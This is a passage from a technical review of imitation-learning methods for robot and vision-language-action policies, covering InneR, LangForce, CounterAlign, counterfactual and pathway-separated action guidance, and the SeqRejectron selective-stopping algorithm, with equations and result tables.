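The fruit in the real-robot experiments may have been especially harmful because the researchers enlarged the dataset with copies of the demonstrations in which the arm and all the objects were rotated together. The fruit therefore kept its position relative to the target. The policy trained with InneR responded 15% to 19% less to the fruit than the one trained with BC, while its response to the task's own objects stayed within 13% of the BC policy's. When the researchers added noise to the measured positions, InneR's success fell about as fast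 as that of the other methods.

The penalty doesn't determine which inputs the policy should ignore. In the lamp example, a policy with derivatives of 1 and 0.5 at both states would also have a penalty of zero, although it relies on the lamp everywhere. The imitation loss has to favour the goal inputs, and it did in the two-goal test because only those inputs were exact. If the irrelevant inputs were perfectly correlated with the goal inputs, neither the loss nor the penalty would favour the goal inputs.

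With 16 inputs, training with InneR took 6.5 times as long for an ordinary network and 5 times as long for a diffusion policy, and the slowdown grows with the number of inputs. Christie and colleagues have not tried InneR on images. Their real robot used a separate vision system that turned the camera picture into a list of object positions.

### Training a VLA to use the instruction

VLAs work from images, so they need other methods. LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, changes the training loss to increase the instruction's influence. It is based on the quantity

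log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

which measures how much more probable the expert's action becomes when the policy receives the instruction ℓ in addition to the image v. If the image alone gives a movement towards the dishwasher a probability of 0.5 and the instruction raises it to 0.9, the difference is 0.59. It is zero if the policy ignores the instruction. By Bayes' rule, it also equals log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v), or how much the action helps to identify the instruction.

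LangForce adds 64 trainable tokens to the vision-language model, and the part of the network that produces movements receives only the output of these tokens. The model processes its input in order, and each token can draw only on what comes before it. If the input is the image, then the 64 tokens, then the instruction, the tokens carry information only from the image. If the instruction comes before them, they carry information from both. Lian and colleagues train the policy in both arrangements, with the loss

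0.7·L(image and instruction) + 0.3·L(image only) − 0.1·R

R = log p(ℓ | v, h) − log p(ℓ | v)

where L is the error in predicting the expert's movement and h is the output of the 64 tokens in the image-only arrangement. The image-only error trains only the part that produces movements, so that it doesn't teach the vision-language model to rely on the scene. In use, the robot needs just the arrangement with the instruction, so LangForce adds no cost at run time.

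In SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success over four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. The reason for the gain isn't entirely clear. In the image-only arrangement, h depends only on the image, so in principle it can't add information about the instruction. R can only help the network use what the image already reveals, which is not the quantity the method started from. The four tasks also use different objects, so they don't test whether the robot follows an unusual request in a familiar scene. By Lian and colleagues' bound, if each scene in the data has only one instruction, there is no information for such a term to recover.

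Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, instead create examples of wrong behaviour. BC only shows a policy what the expert did. If the expert put a bottle on the rack, the same movement paired with the instruction "put the bottle in the cabinet" is an example of what not to do, and it costs nothing to record. CounterAlign uses such examples to train a reward:

1. One discriminator, as in GAIL, learns to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's own.
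2. Another learns whether a movement suits an instruction. Its negative examples are expert recordings in which the program has replaced either the instruction or the movement. The program avoids replacements that are too similar to the original, which might still be correct, and instructions that are so different that the mismatch is obvious.
3. If the program replaces both, the new pair may happen to be correct. CounterAlign therefore treats these examples as unlabelled, using a method designed for a mixture of positive and unlabelled data.
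4. The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two discriminators' outputs.
5. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only stored data, estimates how much future reward follows each of the expert's movements. The policy then trains on the original demonstrations again, with more weight on movements that have a higher value than expected.

Kondoh and colleagues applied this to π₀.₅ and tested it on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows success rates averaged over the four suites, and each rate that went into an average comes from 100 trials.

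| Training | Objects moved | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning without relabelled examples | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| CounterAlign | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Most of the improvement with moved objects came from reinforcement learning itself. The relabelled examples and the other additions mattered more when the instruction changed, accounting for about ten of the 16 percentage points gained. The method also lowered success when the objects looked different, from 89% to 80% on one suite and from 90% to 82% on another. On a real robot, CounterAlign did better than BC on all four tasks, by 5 to 25 percentage points, but this test moved the objects and didn't change the instructions.

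The mismatched pairs train the reward, but the policy still learns only from the original pairs with new weights. If every blue counter in the data appears with the dishwasher, the colour still predicts every movement the policy trains on, however large the weights are. Kondoh and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on relabelled examples, but this didn't help consistently.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

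If retraining is too expensive, a developer can alter the movements that a finished policy produces. Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which computes two movements for the same image, one with the instruction and one without. It then combines them as

a = a_without + ω·(a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1, the result is the ordinary policy. A larger ω amplifies the instruction's effect. Suppose the policy moves the arm 4 cm to the left without an instruction, towards the scene's usual target, and 1 cm to the left when told to fetch an object on the right. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, but the arm still goes left. With ω = 1.5, the shift grows to 4.5 cm, and the arm moves 0.5 cm to the right.

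CAG comes in two versions. The simpler one uses the same VLA for both movements, removing the instruction from its input for one of them. The other trains a second policy that never receives instructions. The table shows the results for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-CF, where each instruction differs from the scene's usual task.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
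|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| With CAG, same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| With CAG, second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the second model, CAG cut the share of runs in which the robot did the old task by about 25 percentage points, but it raised the share in which the robot completed the requested task by only 8.5 points. In the other runs, the robot presumably finished neither task. The gains were also smaller for policies that were worse at following instructions to begin with. OpenVLA-OFT went from 0.4% to 2.1% even with the second model and ω = 3, and π₀ went from 9.6% to 10.4%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that CAG can't create a skill the policy lacks. Larger values of ω also make the movements less accurate.

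Image generators commonly use a technique similar to CAG, and their developers prepare for it by randomly removing the text during training. The same preparation made π₀.₅ worse. After fine-tuning with randomly removed instructions, its success rate on the CF-Spatial suite was 3.7% with CAG, compared with 24.4% for the original policy without CAG. Removing instructions apparently taught the policy to rely on the scene even more.

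On the real robot, CAG raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average, and it combined well with new demonstrations. With two demonstrations of fetching the left cup, CAG raised successes from four to eight out of ten trials. With no demonstrations, the robot failed every trial with or without CAG. CAG increased the time needed to compute the next series of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and its second model nearly doubled the memory needed. Fine-tuning that model for LIBERO took about three hours on eight large graphics processors.

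### Why one dial may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that CAG is too blunt, because the grounding and direct pathways in π₀.₅ can pull the arm in opposite directions. Removing the whole instruction removes both effects, so the difference CAG amplifies mixes them.

Suppose that the grounding pathway contributes 1 cm towards the moved object, the direct pathway contributes 2 cm in the opposite direction, towards the object's old place, and the image alone contributes nothing. The arm then moves 1 cm towards the old place, and CAG with ω = 1.5 increases this error to 1.5 cm. This happened with a can of soup in LIBERO-PRO. π₀.₅ reached the moved can in 21 of 50 runs without CAG, but in only five with it. In most of the other runs with CAG, it closed the gripper on the butter that now stood in the can's old place.

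Their own method, pathway-separated guidance (PSG), handles the two effects separately. π₀.₅ produces a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, and at each step the network predicts an adjustment v. PSG computes v three times: normally, with the grounding pathway blocked, and with the direct pathway blocked. Let g be the difference that the grounding pathway makes, and d the difference that the direct pathway makes. The adjusted prediction is

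v + 5·g − 1·d

so the grounding effect becomes six times as strong, and the direct effect disappears. In the example, the arm moves 6 cm towards the object. To measure g, PSG blocks only the connection between the main camera's image and the names of objects, because attention had followed the moved object there. The position and rotation of the gripper change, but not its opening and closing.

In the LIBERO-PRO suite with different objects, PSG raised the success rate after relocation from 16.6% to 40.8%, while the rate with CAG was 16.4%. With PSG, the robot reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 runs, up from none. The next table compares average success rates in three settings. Its CAG figures are for the version that uses the same model twice.

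| Policy | Training tasks | Objects moved | Different task requested (LIBERO-CF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 96.7% | 31.7% | 12.3% |
| With CAG | 87.7% | 29.6% | 17.9% |
| With PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 18.2% |

These results support the criticism for tests in which objects have moved. When the objects stay in place and only the request changes, the two methods do about equally well, and CAG with a second model does slightly better than either (19.0%). Whole-instruction guidance also made the robot worse at its original tasks, while PSG largely preserved its performance on them. Fang and colleagues found no such loss on their real robot, but they ran far fewer trials.

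PSG handled moved objects almost as well as RSS, a method that needs training and succeeded in 46.1% of these runs. But PSG depends on a grounding effect that already points in the right direction, which π₀.₅ lacks for the barbecue sauce and π₀ apparently lacks in general. Even a correct effect can be too weak. When objects had moved more than 30 cm, PSG increased the share of objects the robot reached from 24% to 50%, and replacing the grounding effect with a push in the true direction raised this to 81%. The task also requires more than reaching the object, and success at these distances rose only from 6% to 13%.

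PSG needs no training, but the developer must have access to the network's internal connections, which a company renting a model may not have. CAG in its simpler form needs only the model's output. At every small step, PSG also needs two additional passes through the part of the network that produces movements. Zhang and colleagues chose the factors 5 and 1 using some of the starting positions they later tested on, so PSG's results may be slightly optimistic.

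### Learning when to stop

Sometimes no repair is reliable because the data don't show which rule the expert followed. The learner can still detect that the possible rules disagree. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, call this selective imitation. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from a training environment, but from the new environment it has only recordings of the situations the expert encountered, not the expert's actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows the road but not how the driver steered.

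The learner has to produce a policy and a rule for stopping. It should rarely stop in the training environment (completeness), and in the new environment it should do nearly as well as the expert up to the point where it stops (soundness). For experts and policies that don't act randomly, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that reproduces all the recorded actions.
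2. Choose one of them to control the robot.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, then stop before taking that action.

In the mug example, "follow the button" and "follow the colour" both fit the matched demonstrations. If the robot follows the colour and a validator follows the button, they agree in the original kitchens. When a user asks for the rack at a blue counter, the robot and validator disagree, and the robot stops instead of taking the mug to the dishwasher.

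If the robot stopped whenever any surviving candidate disagreed, it would stop too often, so the group has to be small. Goel and colleagues proved that it is enough to choose at random among groups of at most 1/ρ validators (rounded up). For any one candidate, the chosen group then reacts too late in at most a fraction ρ of the recordings on average. When ρ = 0.05, each group needs at most 20 validators, regardless of the number of candidates or the length of the runs. The algorithm draws several groups and combines them.

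With n runs from each environment, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of training runs in which the robot stops is at most

6·√(6k·log|Π|/n), where k = log₂(5/δ), rounded up

and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The same expression, multiplied by the highest possible cost of a run, limits how much worse than the expert the robot does before stopping. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 with a million runs of each kind. Foster and colleagues' bound for BC, which covers only the original environment, reaches the same value with a thousand. The new guarantee covers any change in how the environment responds to actions, and its rate can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

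The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, though a variant of the algorithm allows small departures from this. That variant also allows different experts in the two environments, but the guarantee is then weaker. The recordings from the new environment must be made before the robot goes there. Nothing limits how often the robot stops after a large shift, so it may stop in nearly every run.

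When experts act partly at random, two good candidate policies can differ slightly at every step without any single difference being large enough to justify stopping. SeqRejectron therefore adds up the differences between their action probabilities during the run and stops when the total passes a set limit. With such experts, the guarantee improves more slowly as demonstrations are added.

Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments, using 30 labelled demonstrations in each. When the robot stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the run. The last column shows how much of the gap between the original policy and the expert this approach closed in the changed environment.

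| Environment | Change | Runs stopped in the original environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | Harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway (Atari) | Harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | Harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | 60% less motor torque | 1.6% | 51% |

A simpler rule, which stops when enough of the independently trained policies disagree, did about as well outside the pendulum task, so selecting validators carefully often made little difference. Their ability to disagree mattered more. On the walker, validators trained to disagree in the new situations closed 51% of the gap, while near-copies of the original policy closed 16%. Similarly, retraining the same network a few times on the mug demonstrations could produce policies that all follow the counter's colour, and these would never disagree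 enough to stop the robot.

Stopping also has to happen early enough. With a smaller loss of torque, the method closed only 11% to 14% of the gap on the walker. After a single shove at the start of a run, it closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in training. For a robot that carries mugs, the rule has to compare destinations before the arm moves, while the robot can still ask the user.

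Selective imitation doesn't help when nobody recorded the expert's goal. When a cart reaches a fork with two exits, the candidate policies that fit the data well all make the same uncertain prediction about which exit to take. Their predictions don't differ, so the cart doesn't stop.
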